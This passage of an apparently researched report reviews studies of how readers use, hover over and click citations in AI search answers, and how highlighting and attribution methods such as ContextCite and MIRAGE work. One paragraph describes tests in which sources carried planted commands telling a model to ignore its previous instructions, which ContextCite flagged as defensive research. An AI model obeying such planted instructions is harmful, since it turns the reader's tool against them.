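| Opened another article | 52.9% | 32.1% |
| Searched again | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| Browsed elsewhere on the site | 15.5% | 10.8% |
| Ended the session | 21.1% | 21.3% |

The 14.3% figure probably overstates how often readers clicked on the citations themselves. Lee and colleagues counted an article as a cited source if an AI answer had cited it earlier in the same session, even if the reader opened it from the ordinary results below. However, the total number of searches includes some with no AI answer in the records, which lowers the figure.

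Even so, the difference from Pew's 1% is large, and the setting probably explains much of it. Someone who searches a newspaper's site has already chosen the publisher and often wants an article to read, while someone who asks Google for the diameter of Ganymede may want only the number. Opening a cited article was still far from universal at the *Post*, where at least 2,547 of the readers with AI answers, or about 23%, did so at some point in the experiment.

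### What people say they do

Surveys give a much higher figure than browsing records. Jarboe (2026), in *AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers*, cites a survey by the research company GWI in which 50% of daily AI Overviews users said they click on the sources, compared with 14% of occasional users.

The survey and Pew can both be right, because the survey's 50% is a share of people and Pew's 1% is a share of visits. Someone who sees 100 Overviews and opens one source can truthfully say they click on sources. Daily users also have more chances to click, which may explain part of the gap between them and occasional users.

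About 58% of Pew's panel, or roughly 520 people, saw at least one Overview during the month, and they averaged about 24 different searches that produced one. At a click rate of 1%, each would open a cited source once every few months on average. Half of a similar group might well remember having done it. People may also overstate a habit that sounds responsible, and the survey can't separate exaggeration from honest recollection of a rare event. Even in a laboratory-style trial, the checking rate was only 9.77%.

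### What a click measures

A click shows that someone opened a page, but not why they opened it, how much they read, or whether they compared it with the answer. Lee and colleagues note that readers may click to verify an answer, get more detail or fill a gap, and that those who don't click may be satisfied or have lost interest. At the *Post*, many people who opened a cited article may simply have wanted to read the news.

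Readers can also check an answer without opening its sources. They may already know the subject or see enough in a hover card, and the layout affects how often they hover or click. They may also look the claim up separately, as academic researchers did in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026). One copied a reference into Google Scholar to see whether the publication existed, and another searched Google for the name of a project the model had mentioned. Pew would have counted the second as continuing to search Google. At the *Post*, searches followed by another search doubled when readers had AI answers. Some of the follow-up searches may have been checks, though others were surely new questions.

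People who open a source can still fail to check the claim. In the same study, two researchers followed links that led to a missing page or the wrong one. A third opened a link in Consensus, a search tool for academic papers, which had wrongly labelled a paper as a systematic review. The researcher believed the label and discarded the paper.

Time spent on a page is also a poor guide to whether someone checked a claim. Google has argued that people who click after seeing an Overview make "higher quality" visits and are likely to stay longer. Agarwal and Sen tested this by recording how often people returned to the results with the back button, how long they stayed, and how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything else. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports that the updated experiment found no measurable difference between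 clicks with and without summaries. This counts against Google's claim, but none of these measures shows whether readers verified anything. A reader who opens Cool Cosmos, sees 5,268 km and goes straight back has checked the figure, but the experiment would record a low-quality visit.

### Why readers skip the sources

Click records don't show why people leave sources unopened, so Visani Scozzi and colleagues watched 11 PhD students and 5 postdoctoral researchers work. Each spent half an hour on a task from their own research, using a language model of their choice and thinking aloud. The team didn't tell them beforehand that the study was about verification, because knowing this might have made them more careful.

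Many participants put off checking. Six said they would verify information when they used it in a paper, thesis or other work. One explained, "I'm not going to report something that I'm not sure if is accurate". A click record from the original session would not show whether they checked later or forgot.

Others decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. Six participants noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without looking further. One saw that a summary had named the wrong version of GPT-4 but decided the mistake didn't matter. The same person checked a statement about where a dataset came from, because the task was to understand the dataset. People looking for new ideas sometimes ignored the sources, while those looking for literature checked them closely because the sources were what they wanted.

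Participants often became suspicious and went to the source when an answer conflicted with something they knew. When they asked for a summary of a paper they hadn't read, they had nothing to compare it with and often accepted it. One participant met an unfamiliar term, said "I have never heard of this", and concluded that it was probably useful. Although some participants took extra care with unfamiliar subjects, the pattern is worrying because a reader who relies on noticing something odd is least likely to check an answer on subjects where errors are hardest to notice.

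A successful check could also discourage further ones. One participant, who had received inaccurate quotations before, looked up a quotation in the original paper and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. Satisfied, the participant didn't check the next two quotations. A general distrust of language models didn't prevent this. Nine of the 16 participants said they didn't trust the models but used them because they were useful.

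Checking was also hard because the tools rarely showed where in a source a claim came from, so participants had to search for the words. One pasted "mind perception theory" into a paper's search box and found nothing, then deleted "theory" and found the passage. Searching failed for others because the model had reworded the source or they couldn't remember the exact phrase. Some sources didn't fit the question even though their titles did, and readers could discover this only by opening them.

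The study had 16 participants, all from universities, so it can't show how common these reasons are. The participants probably cared more about accuracy than most people do. This makes their reasons for not checking sources more significant, because people with less at stake have even less reason to check.

CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes interviews with 20 people who use AI to find news. They scanned citations for names such as CNN or the *New York Times* and took these as a sign of credibility, often without opening the sources. Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, said some participants called this a "transitive property", meaning that because they trusted CNN, they could trust an AI answer that cited it. The participants knew the answers weren't perfect but thought the convenience was worth it, and many still went to established outlets for important stories.

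The academics in the think-aloud study similarly judged sources by their names. One rejected a paper because its journal didn't sound highly ranked, and others dismissed blogs and Wikipedia. This is a reasonable first filter because it takes a second and can remove sources a reader wouldn't believe anyway.

However, readers who check only the publisher's name can't tell whether the AI reported or cited the article correctly. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center found that chatbots misattributed quotations, invented links and sometimes cited copies of articles instead of the originals.

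## Does it matter whether citations sit in the text or in a separate list?

The position of citations affects how often people open sources, but there is little evidence on whether it helps them catch errors. The main experiments on position measured mouse activity, self-reported knowledge, opinions and impressions of transparency. Most products put markers in the text and also list the sources elsewhere, so they differ mainly in where readers find a source's details.

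### An experiment with five layouts

He and Liu tested their four source displays, plus an interface with no sources, on 394 people in the United States. Each person used one randomly assigned interface to research a policy question with a chatbot. The questions were whether the US government should provide universal healthcare, whether it should regulate social media more strictly to curb misinformation, and whether the country should permit clinical use of gene editing that alters inherited DNA. Participants had at least four exchanges with the chatbot and wrote an essay of at least 50 words. The same Perplexity model generated the answers in every interface.

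| Layout | Details visible without any action? | Details close to the marker? | Hovers on source cards per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | No | No | 3.8 |
| Hover card | No | Yes | 5.2 |
| Footer list | Yes | No | 26.7 |
| Aligned sidebar | Yes | Yes | 24.0 |

Clicks were rare in every layout. The collapsible list had the most, at 0.85 per person, and the hover card had the fewest, at 0.32.

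The experiment compares four places to put a source's details when the text already has clickable markers. The interfaces with lists had these markers too, so it is not a pure test of markers against lists.

### Whether previews replace clicks

He and Liu suggest that people with hover cards clicked less because the preview already gave them the details. A second experiment in *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) supports this. It compared the same four layouts with 372 new participants and recorded more of what they did. This time, everyone had to cite at least four sources in the essay and watched a video on how to use the citations before starting.

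| Average per person | Collapsible list | Hover card | Footer list | Aligned sidebar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times they opened a source | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Seconds spent reading sources | 69 | 23 | 41 | 52 |
| Hovers on markers in the text | 18.2 | 16.6 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Hovers on source cards | 5.5 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 33.1 |

The collapsible list again led people to open the most sources and the hover card the fewest. With the collapsible list, a marker shows nothing about its source, so clicking is a quick way to find out what the source is.

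Whether fewer clicks are a bad sign depends on what the preview contains. If a hover card shows the Cool Cosmos sentence with Ganymede's diameter, the reader can check the figure without leaving the answer. If it shows only the opening lines of NASA's page, the reader has to open the page to check. The experiments didn't measure how often the snippets on He and Liu's cards included the text supporting the claim, so the drop in clicks could mean faster checking, less checking, or both.

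Google expects previews to have the opposite effect. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* (June 2026), it explains that it added website previews to its AI answers to encourage people to click through. Searchers may behave differently from people writing essays, but He and Liu's results give some reason to doubt that previews will increase clicks.

People spent an average of about 15 seconds on each source they opened with the collapsible list and 18 to 20 seconds with the other layouts (total reading time divided by the number of openings). That is enough time to find a number on a short page, but probably not a qualification in a long report.

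He and Liu conclude that the footer may support longer, uninterrupted reading, because reading sessions averaged 11.7 seconds with the footer and 7.0 seconds with hover cards. But those averages probably count people who opened nothing as zero, and more people in the hover-card group opened nothing. Among people who opened sources, the time per source was nearly the same in both layouts.

### What a hover measures

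In the first experiment, people hovered over source cards roughly five to seven times as often when the cards were always visible. Some of this increase is probably stray pointer movement rather than attention, because visible cards take up space and a pointer can cross them while someone scrolls or moves to another part of the screen. In the second experiment, the chatbot filled the left three-quarters of the screen and the essay editor the right quarter, so a pointer moving between them might cross the sidebar.

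Counting only hovers on cards also makes the hover-card layout look worse than it is, because a reader opens the preview by resting the pointer on the marker and can then read the card without touching it. In the second experiment, hovers on markers and cards together came to about 23 per person for the hover card, 24 for the collapsible list, 36 for the footer and 41 for the sidebar. The visible layouts still got more hovers, but less than twice as many.

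Even hovers on markers are hard to interpret. People with the collapsible list hovered over markers slightly more often than people with hover cards, although He and Liu describe only the hover-card interface as opening a preview that way. Many of these hovers must have had a purpose other than opening a preview. One likely purpose was citing, because participants could drag a marker into their essay, and they cited between five and six sources each.

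The same problem affects what He and Liu call checking while writing. With the sidebar, 52% of writing actions led directly to an interaction with a citation, compared with 32% with the collapsible list. Participants may have been verifying what they had just written or looking for their next required source.

Hovers can also underestimate attention, because people can read a visible card without moving the mouse. Eye tracking would measure attention better.

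People hover over references much less often when they don't have to cite anything. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 12 undergraduates judged the accuracy of answers from nine commercial chatbots and were given no instructions about the references. ChatGPT had the highest hover and click rates of the nine, at about 22% for hovers and 12% for clicks.

### Self-reported knowledge and the number of citations

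He and Liu's first experiment also asked people to rate their knowledge of the topic, interest in it and agreement with the policy before and after the task. He and Liu report that the footer and sidebar reduced gains in knowledge, and that this effect reversed as the number of citations rose.

Their statistical model lets the effect of a layout depend on how many citations the chatbot gave. It does this with an interaction term, which adds a fixed amount to the effect for each citation:

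Effect of a layout = effect at zero citations + (change per citation × number of citations)

Compared with the interface without sources, the footer has an estimated effect of −1.28 at zero citations, and this rises by 0.05 with each citation. The sidebar has an estimated effect of −1.93 at zero citations, rising by 0.08 with each citation.

| Number of citations | Effect of footer on knowledge gain | Effect of sidebar on knowledge gain |
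|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.28 | −1.93 |
| 10 | −0.78 | −1.13 |
| 20 | −0.28 | −0.33 |
| 30 | +0.22 | +0.47 |
| 40 | +0.72 | +1.27 |

These are log-odds, not points on the rating scale. An effect of −1.28 means the odds of reporting a larger gain are about 72% lower than they would be without sources, and +0.22 means they are about 25% higher.

The effect turns positive at about 26 citations for the footer (1.28 ÷ 0.05) and 24 for the sidebar (1.93 ÷ 0.08). Because He and Liu rounded the coefficients to two decimal places, the true figures could be anywhere from 23 to 29 for the footer and 23 to 26 for the sidebar.

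The "negative effect" of a visible layout is therefore its estimated effect when there are no citations to display, an unrealistic case for a source list. In the second experiment, which used the same Perplexity model, people saw about 26 citations over the session. If the first experiment was similar and counted citations in the same way, a typical participant was close to the crossing point, where the layout made almost no difference to self-reported knowledge.

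How quickly a user would reach 24 to 26 citations depends on the product. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that four versions of ChatGPT cited an average of 5.5 to 7.8 pages per answer, including some supporting pages that ChatGPT may not have displayed separately. At that rate, a user would reach that total in three to five answers. DeepSeek averaged only 2.1 references per answer in the comparison of nine chatbots, so a user would need about twelve answers.

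The estimates are also limited because He and Liu assigned layouts at random, but not the number of citations. People who asked broader questions may have received more citations and also learned more, whatever the layout. The model controls for the number of messages and the length of the answers, but this only partly addresses the problem.

It also adjusts for how often people hovered over sources, how often they clicked, and how long they took, all of which the layout affects. If a sidebar helped people learn by getting them to look at more sources, the adjustment would remove some of that benefit from the sidebar's estimated effect.

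Finally, the participants rated their own knowledge instead of taking a test. Someone who sees a column of unfamiliar sources may realise how much there is to learn and give a lower rating, even if they learned as much as anyone else.

The results for interest in the topic are less favourable to showing sources. At zero citations, the estimated effects of the hover card (−2.84) and the sidebar (−2.69) are larger. Each citation adds only 0.07, so the effects would turn positive at about 41 and 38 citations respectively. In a session with 26 citations, both layouts would still be associated with less interest than an interface without sources, and He and Liu don't establish why.

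### Trust, usefulness and the quality of essays

Layout had little apparent effect on what people thought of the chatbot. In the first experiment, He and Liu tested 48 coefficients for ratings of credibility, relevance, confidence, satisfaction, usefulness and quality. Four were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would be expected to produce two or three. The second experiment found no significant effect of layout on transparency, trust or confidence.

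He and Liu conclude that designers have a "design safety zone" in which they can make sources more prominent, or add some friction, without losing users' trust. This conclusion is a little stronger than the experiment supports. Each group had only about 90 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and a product people use every day might annoy them in ways a 23-minute task would not.

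The strongest evidence for the sidebar comes from the essays in the second experiment, which GPT-5.1 scored on skills such as combining several sources, weighing evidence and answering counterarguments. At zero citations, sidebar users' overall score was 0.36 lower than that of collapsible-list users, but the gap shrank by 0.02 with each citation, so the two groups would score equally at about 18 citations. For combining sources, they would score equally at about 22. With the usual 26 citations, sidebar users would do slightly better on both measures.

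He and Liu think the sidebar works as a kind of external memory, because the sources stay in view while people write. This is plausible, and the benefit would grow with the number of sources. As citations increased, hover card users' scores for weighing evidence improved relative to those of collapsible list users. But the scores measure how well an essay is argued, not whether its facts are right, so an essay could score well by skilfully combining sources that the chatbot had misrepresented.

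People didn't seem to notice the sidebar's advantage. They rated its links as less useful than the collapsible list's unless there were roughly 35 or more citations. At 26 citations, the estimates suggest that people wrote slightly better essays with the sidebar but rated its links as slightly less useful. A company that chose its layout based on user ratings might therefore reject the one that helped people more.

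The footer was a problem in longer conversations because each list stays under its own answer and scrolls out of view. After the fourth message, people with footers cited sources much less, while citing tended to increase over the conversation in the other groups. Only about 39% of participants continued past the fourth message, so the drop is based on a minority of them.

### The sidebar and persuasion

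In the first experiment, only the sidebar layout significantly increased people's agreement with the policy they had researched, with an estimate of +1.89 at zero citations. This could matter more than the results for knowledge, because all three topics were political controversies. Citations are supposed to help readers question an answer, but a sidebar of sources could discourage them from doing so if it makes the answer more persuasive.

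Someone who becomes more favourable to universal healthcare after reading good evidence for it has responded sensibly. But He and Liu didn't measure whether the people who changed their minds had read the sources, or whether the sources justified the change. The same visual effect could also make a claim more persuasive when its source doesn't support it.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. He and Liu write that the effect doesn't require many citations, because the interaction with citation count wasn't statistically significant. But their best estimate of that interaction is −0.06 per citation, which, if accurate, would shrink the effect from 1.89 at zero citations to about 0.33 at 26. In ordinary use, the sidebar could persuade people substantially or hardly at all. A larger experiment with deliberately flawed answers would be the best way to find out.

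### Markers, lists or both

In *How Should Generative AI Cite Sources?*, Liang, Yang and Sun (2026) built AI systems that cited sources in a list, in the text, or both ways, and ran an online experiment on how transparent each version seemed. He and Liu's design leaves out this comparison.

The list and the in-text citations each increased perceived transparency, and combining them increased it only slightly more than one format alone. This may help explain why He and Liu found no difference in perceived transparency among their four layouts. If markers in the text already make a system seem transparent, changing where the details appear may not add much.

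Lists worked better when the task had a less specific goal. One possible explanation is that people with such goals use sources for further reading rather than to verify a claim. Someone who wants to learn about Jupiter's moons may be happy with a list of good pages to explore, while someone who wants Ganymede's diameter needs to know which page contains it.

Perceived transparency is an impression, and Liang and colleagues' findings don't show whether people checked more claims or caught more mistakes.

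Commercial data on placement are suggestive at best. *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* (Goodwin) describes a leaked OpenAI file in which users rarely clicked links in the main answer but clicked those in the sidebar and citations at rates of 6–10%. This difference doesn't show that moving links to a sidebar would increase clicks, because users who open ChatGPT's sidebar have usually shown some interest in the sources already, while links in the answer appear to everyone. The file came from a LinkedIn post by an executive at a content software company.

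### Where current products put citations

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* asked each of nine chatbots 30 questions and studied the 1,517 references in their answers. All nine chatbots cited sources in the text. Six also used a sidebar, five a footer and two a header. Seven showed something when the user hovered over a reference, and five used numbers as markers. The data come from the first week of July 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models and changed some of the designs, so the counts may now differ.

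Google has since moved more of its links into the text. In December 2025, it announced more in-line links in AI Mode, along with short statements explaining why a link might be worth visiting (Stein and Zaidi, 2025, *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*). In May 2026, it promised more links right next to the relevant text, such as a link to a cycling guide beside a bullet point about the terrain on a bike route (*5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*). In October 2026, it extended the change to more answers in AI Mode and AI Overviews (Gangwar, 2026, *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites*). It also moved the links higher up, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses*.

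These changes should make it easier to connect a claim with its source, but Google presents them mainly as a way to help people explore the web and to send visitors to websites. A link chosen because the page is worth visiting may not lead to evidence for the sentence beside it. For example, the cycling guide might be worth reading but contain no information about the hill in the bullet point.

Google has been less consistent about its source cards and icons. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode & ChatGPT Tests Bottom Card Citations* (2026) described two tests in July. In AI Mode, the citation cards moved to the bottom of the page when someone opened an unpaid product listing. ChatGPT's test was different, despite the headline. Clicking a citation opened a box of sources over the page.

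Three reports from the autumn show that Google's design for AI Overviews is still unsettled. In late October, Schwartz (2026) reported a test that removed the card of source links from the desktop page (*Google Testing Dropping Citations Cards From AI Overviews*). On 11 November, he reported another that moved the source icons from the top of the Overview to the bottom (*Google Placing Citation/Source Icons At Bottom Of AI Overviews*). Six days later, he wrote that Google seemed to have rolled out a version in which the cards on the right, previously faded until the user clicked into the Overview, were fully visible (*Google AI Overviews With Unfaded Citation Cards*).

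As of mid-November, Google appeared to be keeping the side cards and making them more prominent, though users in different tests may see different pages. In He and Liu's experiments, always-visible cards got many more hovers than hidden ones but did not produce the most clicks. If Google's users behave similarly, the new design may make more people aware of who the sources are without leading many to open them.

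### Which sentences should have a marker

A system with in-text citations also has to decide which sentences need a citation. Citing every sentence clutters the answer, while citing too few leaves important claims without a source to check. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked 402 people which sentences they thought most needed a citation and compared their choices with those of 11 language models.

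The sentences came from Wikipedia, where editors had flagged each one for a problem such as vague wording, doubtful accuracy, technical jargon or an unsourced medical claim. Ando and Harada sorted them into eight categories, paired sentences from different categories, and asked which of the two should have a citation. After they removed pairs with broken text, 2,596 remained.

People most often wanted citations for medical sentences, which they chose more than half the time against every other category. They chose the medical sentence 75.9% of the time when the alternative was vague and 66.3% when it was unclear. Most other comparisons were much closer to even. The larger models also agreed with people more often about medical sentences than about most other kinds.

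People and some of the models differed more clearly on sentences with numbers. People chose these sentences for citation 61.9% of the time. Mistral Small was furthest from the human figure at 48.0%, while GPT-5 (61.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (61.0%) nearly matched it. A sentence giving Ganymede's diameter is the kind that people in the study tended to want cited.

Ando and Harada also report that models gave too little priority to sentences with personal names, but people chose these sentences only 51.7% of the time, barely more than chance. Llama 70B had the lowest rate of any model, at 41.3%.

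The models chose to cite sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked "citation needed" more often than people did. People chose these sentences 58.7% of the time, while Llama 70B chose them 74.8% of the time. Ando and Harada suspect that models learned this from Wikipedia, which is common in training data. If so, the models are partly imitating Wikipedia's editors, who may disagree with ordinary readers about what needs a source.

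Overall, the best model matched the human choice 62.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This score is hard to judge because only one person rated each pair, so the study can't show how often two people would agree. If they would agree only 65% of the time, the best models would already be close to the limit. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Ando and Harada trained models with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour the option people chose over the one they rejected. Agreement rose by an average of 5.8% relative to the original scores. The smallest model improved the most, while two others got slightly worse.

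The forced choice also doesn't show how many sentences in an answer need citations, since participants had to pick one sentence from each pair even if both needed a source or neither did. Nor does it show which sentences are most likely to be wrong. To prevent harm, a designer would want to combine people's preferences with data on where models make mistakes and how much those mistakes matter. For medical claims, both the preferences and the stakes favor citing sources, yet Agnoli and colleagues found that Google's health overviews were more likely to have no citations when the question was high-risk.

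## Do highlighted source passages make claims easier to check?

Even when a citation marker follows the right sentence, the reader still has to find the supporting passage in the source. Highlighting can save that search, and two experiments that timed readers found it made them faster. Its effect on accuracy is less settled. Linked highlights helped people notice errors in summaries of medical notes, but highlighted answers to maths and reading questions led students to accept more mistakes.

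### Three things that colour can mean

Coloured text can show where a claim came from, how well it matches the source, or how confident the model was when writing it. These signals can conflict. The table applies each meaning to the earlier error in which the model gives Ganymede's diameter as 5,628 km instead of 5,268 km.

| What the colour shows | What the reader sees | What the reader learns |
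|---|---|---|
| Origin | The Cool Cosmos sentence has a coloured background | Where to look |
| Match with the source | "5,628 km" is red | The source disagrees |
| Model's confidence | "5,628 km" could be red or green | How probable the model found those words |

Confidence scores often come from token probabilities. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes how a model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and how low values mark places where invented content is more likely. But a model can also give a high probability to a mistake.

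Readers easily confuse these meanings. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users about confidence labels and percentages. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its answer, so they didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during a single interview. A red-to-green scale without a clear key gives readers even less information about what is being measured.

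The names of displays can also mislead. Attribution gradients, for example, list the evidence for each claim and don't involve colour shading.

### How software finds the words behind a claim

To highlight the parts of a source that a claim came from, software has to estimate how much each part affected the claim. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this by removing parts of the source and measuring how the probability of the answer changes.

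As an illustration, suppose the prompt contains three sentences and the model has written "5,268 km". The software removes one sentence at a time and calculates how probable the same words would be without it.

| Sentence removed | Probability of "5,268 km" | Log-odds | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 2.20 | – |
| Cool Cosmos, on the diameter | 0.25 | −1.10 | 3.30 |
| NASA, on Ganymede's rank | 0.87 | 1.90 | 0.30 |
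| NASA, on Ganymede's discovery | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.00 |

An interface could then colour the Cool Cosmos sentence deeply, the sentence about rank faintly and the last one not at all. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p) where p is the probability, show changes near certainty more clearly than probabilities do. For example, a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 cuts the odds from 99:1 to 9:1.

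Removing one sentence at a time requires a separate calculation for every sentence, and it can miss evidence that appears twice. If both web pages gave the diameter as 5,268 km, removing either page's sentence would change little, so neither sentence would get much colour.

ContextCite removes random sets of sentences instead, so some trials leave out both copies. It then fits an equation to the results:

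Predicted log-odds = a constant + the weights of all the sentences left in

Each sentence's weight becomes its score. The fitting method, lasso, sets many small weights to zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, ContextCite needed only 32 trials. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways to reduce the computation needed for one-at-a-time removal, such as running it on a smaller model, but the smaller the model, the less closely its scores matched the original model's.

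*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes MIRAGE, a method that works on individual tokens. MIRAGE first compares the model's predictions for each token of the answer with and without the documents, and selects the tokens whose predictions shifted most. For each of these, it determines what the model would have written without the documents.

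MIRAGE then calculates a saliency score for every token in the source. The score measures how much a small change in that token would affect the model's choice between the two words. MIRAGE highlights the tokens with the highest scores. It needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a company that builds on a closed model can't use it.

### Why influence is not support

ContextCite and MIRAGE both estimate which source text led the model to write a claim. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this contributive attribution, as opposed to corroborative attribution, which finds text that supports the claim.

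A passage's influence score may not match how well it supports the claim. If the model misreads the Cool Cosmos sentence and writes 5,628, that sentence gets a high score because it led to the mistake. An unfaithful citation, which supports a claim the model wrote from memory, may get a score near zero.

Hidden instructions are an extreme case of text that can influence an answer without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested sources containing planted commands, such as one telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. When the attacks worked, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential part of the source more than 95% of the time. This makes ContextCite useful for detecting attacks, but readers would be misled if they took its highlighting as a sign of support.

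For simple questions, the documents that influence an answer are often the ones that support it. Qi and colleagues tested MIRAGE on short factual questions in five languages, using human labels of which documents supported each answer. With a threshold tuned on labelled examples, MIRAGE agreed with the labels 86.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the better of two systems designed to detect support.

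Schreieder and colleagues define highlight gradients as colouring that shows a source's influence, but they also write that the gradients let users identify the supporting evidence. Someone checking a claim needs evidence that supports it, and a highlight based on influence doesn't guarantee that the passage does.

### An experiment on trust and ease of checking

*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) compared source highlighting with reference numbers. Its 104 participants, all employees of one technology company, saw a question about Beyoncé's films and co-stars, an answer, and a short extract from Wikipedia.

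About half of the answer was wrong. It swapped the years of two films, called *Austin Powers in Goldmember* a documentary, and listed Foxxy Cleopatra, the character Beyoncé played, as a co-star. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the system and how easy it was to determine the answer's accuracy.

| Display | Trust | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|
| No markings | 2.63 | 4.29 |
| Reference numbers | 3.40 | 3.81 |
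| Highlighted source | 3.23 | 3.81 |

Both displays significantly raised trust and lowered the ease rating, with no significant difference between them on either measure. Participants preferred both to the plain version, although some found the markings overwhelming or distracting.

Summaries of the study tend to omit the lower rating for ease of checking. In their abstract, Do and colleagues report that source highlighting and reference numbers raised trust, but not that they made checking seem harder. Schreieder and colleagues cite the study as their example of highlight gradients and don't mention the lower rating either.

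The result doesn't show that highlighting makes checking harder in general, because participants had little text to search. Every version, including the plain one, showed a source extract of only a few sentences next to the answer. Highlighting would save much more work on a long source, such as NASA's page about Ganymede.

The order of the displays may also have affected the ratings. Everyone saw the plain version first and the two source displays last, after six designs that coloured the answer by how well it matched the source. People who had just seen mistakes marked in red may have found a highlighted source unhelpful by comparison.

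Another weakness was that this study coloured only the source, although Schreieder and colleagues' definition of highlighting allows colour on both the answer and the evidence. Participants could see that the answer drew on a highlighted sentence, but not which claim the sentence went with. The reference numbers did make that connection, but participants gave them the same ease rating as the highlighting.

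This may be because the markings showed where the answer's words came from, whether or not the source supported the claim. For example, the claim that Beyoncé starred in *The Fighting Temptations* in 2002 had two numbers after it. One led to a sentence about that film, and the other led to a sentence about *Austin Powers* that contained the year 2002. A reader had to compare both sentences with the claim to discover the mix-up.

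Do and colleagues wrote the answer and made the markings by hand, so participants never encountered a misplaced highlight. More importantly, the ease ratings measure how checking felt, and the study didn't test whether anyone became better at judging which claims were right.

### Colouring the answer by how well it matches

The same participants gave three of the designs that coloured the answer from red to green better ease ratings than the plain version, which scored 4.29. Colouring only the words that matched the source poorly scored 4.88, colouring every phrase scored 4.74, and colouring every word scored 4.72. These differences were statistically significant, but the other three designs did not differ significantly from the plain version.

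This kind of colour leaves readers less to judge for themselves, which may be why it seemed more helpful than source highlighting. But it is only as reliable as the scores behind it, which the researchers had assigned by hand.

A second experiment did not replicate the advantage. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports the original ratings again and adds results from another 104 IBM employees. These participants saw a question about medicine or human resources, with scores that software calculated by comparing the flawed answer with a correct one.

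This time, participants didn't rate any of the six designs as significantly easier to check than the plain version, which scored 4.81. They rated colouring every word (4.23) and attaching a numerical score to every word (3.57) as significantly harder to check. Five of the six designs still raised trust. Do and colleagues suggest that the new answers had too many markings, with 17 or 39 marked terms instead of 10.

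They nevertheless write in the abstract that colouring every phrase made checking easier, although the effect was statistically significant only in the first experiment. Warren and colleagues also mention only the gains in trust and ease when they describe this research.

Trust is a particularly poor reason to choose a design, because hiding the claims that readers most need to check can increase it. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested ways of handling doubtful content with 148 people and found that hiding or blurring it produced more trust than the alternatives.

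Colour can also show how closely a quotation matches its source. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 26 creative professionals developed climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted research documents. One version underlined quotations in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match and red for a weak one. Clicking a quotation opened the document at the right place. The other version had neither feature, but both had numbered citations that opened the source.

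| Average per person | Without underlines | With underlines |
|---|---|---|
| Hovers on citations or underlines | 3.5 | 21.4 |
| Times they opened a source | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Rated ease of verification (1–7) | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.6 | 5.1 |

Only the increases in hovers and trust were statistically significant. Xu and colleagues describe a "verification paradox", in which people checked more without feeling that checking had become easier. But nearly 95% of the hovers in the new version were on underlines, which the other version didn't have. Hovers on the numbered citations fell to about one per person.

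There is better evidence that the colours directed attention. Among people who hovered over both kinds, quotations with a low match score received an average of 3.2 hovers each, compared with 0.9 for those with a high score. The researchers also reviewed all 84 quotations with yellow or red warning underlines and confirmed that 79 were faulty, including 37 that the model had made up and 36 that it had attributed to the wrong source.

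They didn't review the other 1,256 quotations, so the study can't show how many faulty ones had a green underline. It also didn't measure whether participants kept bad quotations out of their stories.

### Speed and error detection

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested whether highlighting helped people answer questions correctly. In its interface, hovering over a phrase in an AI-written summary highlights the matching passage in the source beside it. GPT-4 created these links after writing the summary.

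The participants, whose median age was 60, answered questions about patients' medical notes. Some summaries of these notes contained real GPT-4 errors. The questions were deliberately tricky, requiring readers to notice that the summary and the note disagreed and then select every correct option from a list of five. Each of the 20 people who finished the study answered half of these questions with links and half without.

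With links, participants answered 70% of the questions about faulty summaries correctly, compared with 12.5% without. They also took 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9. For summaries that medical experts had checked, they scored 90% with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

People did not rate the questions as easier when they had links, and they were no more confident in their answers. A display can greatly improve performance without making the task feel easier, which is a reason to be cautious about ease ratings, including those in the Beyoncé study.

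Students were worse at spotting errors when answers were highlighted, in an experiment by Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) reported in *HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought). Their method prompts a model to mark the key facts in a question and then the parts of its answer that use them, with each fact and its use in the same colour. The highlights link the answer to the question, not to outside sources, though some questions included a passage to read.

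Nguyen and colleagues gave 63 students ten answers each and up to two minutes to decide whether each one was correct. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw highlighted answers, and the other saw answers with the highlights removed.

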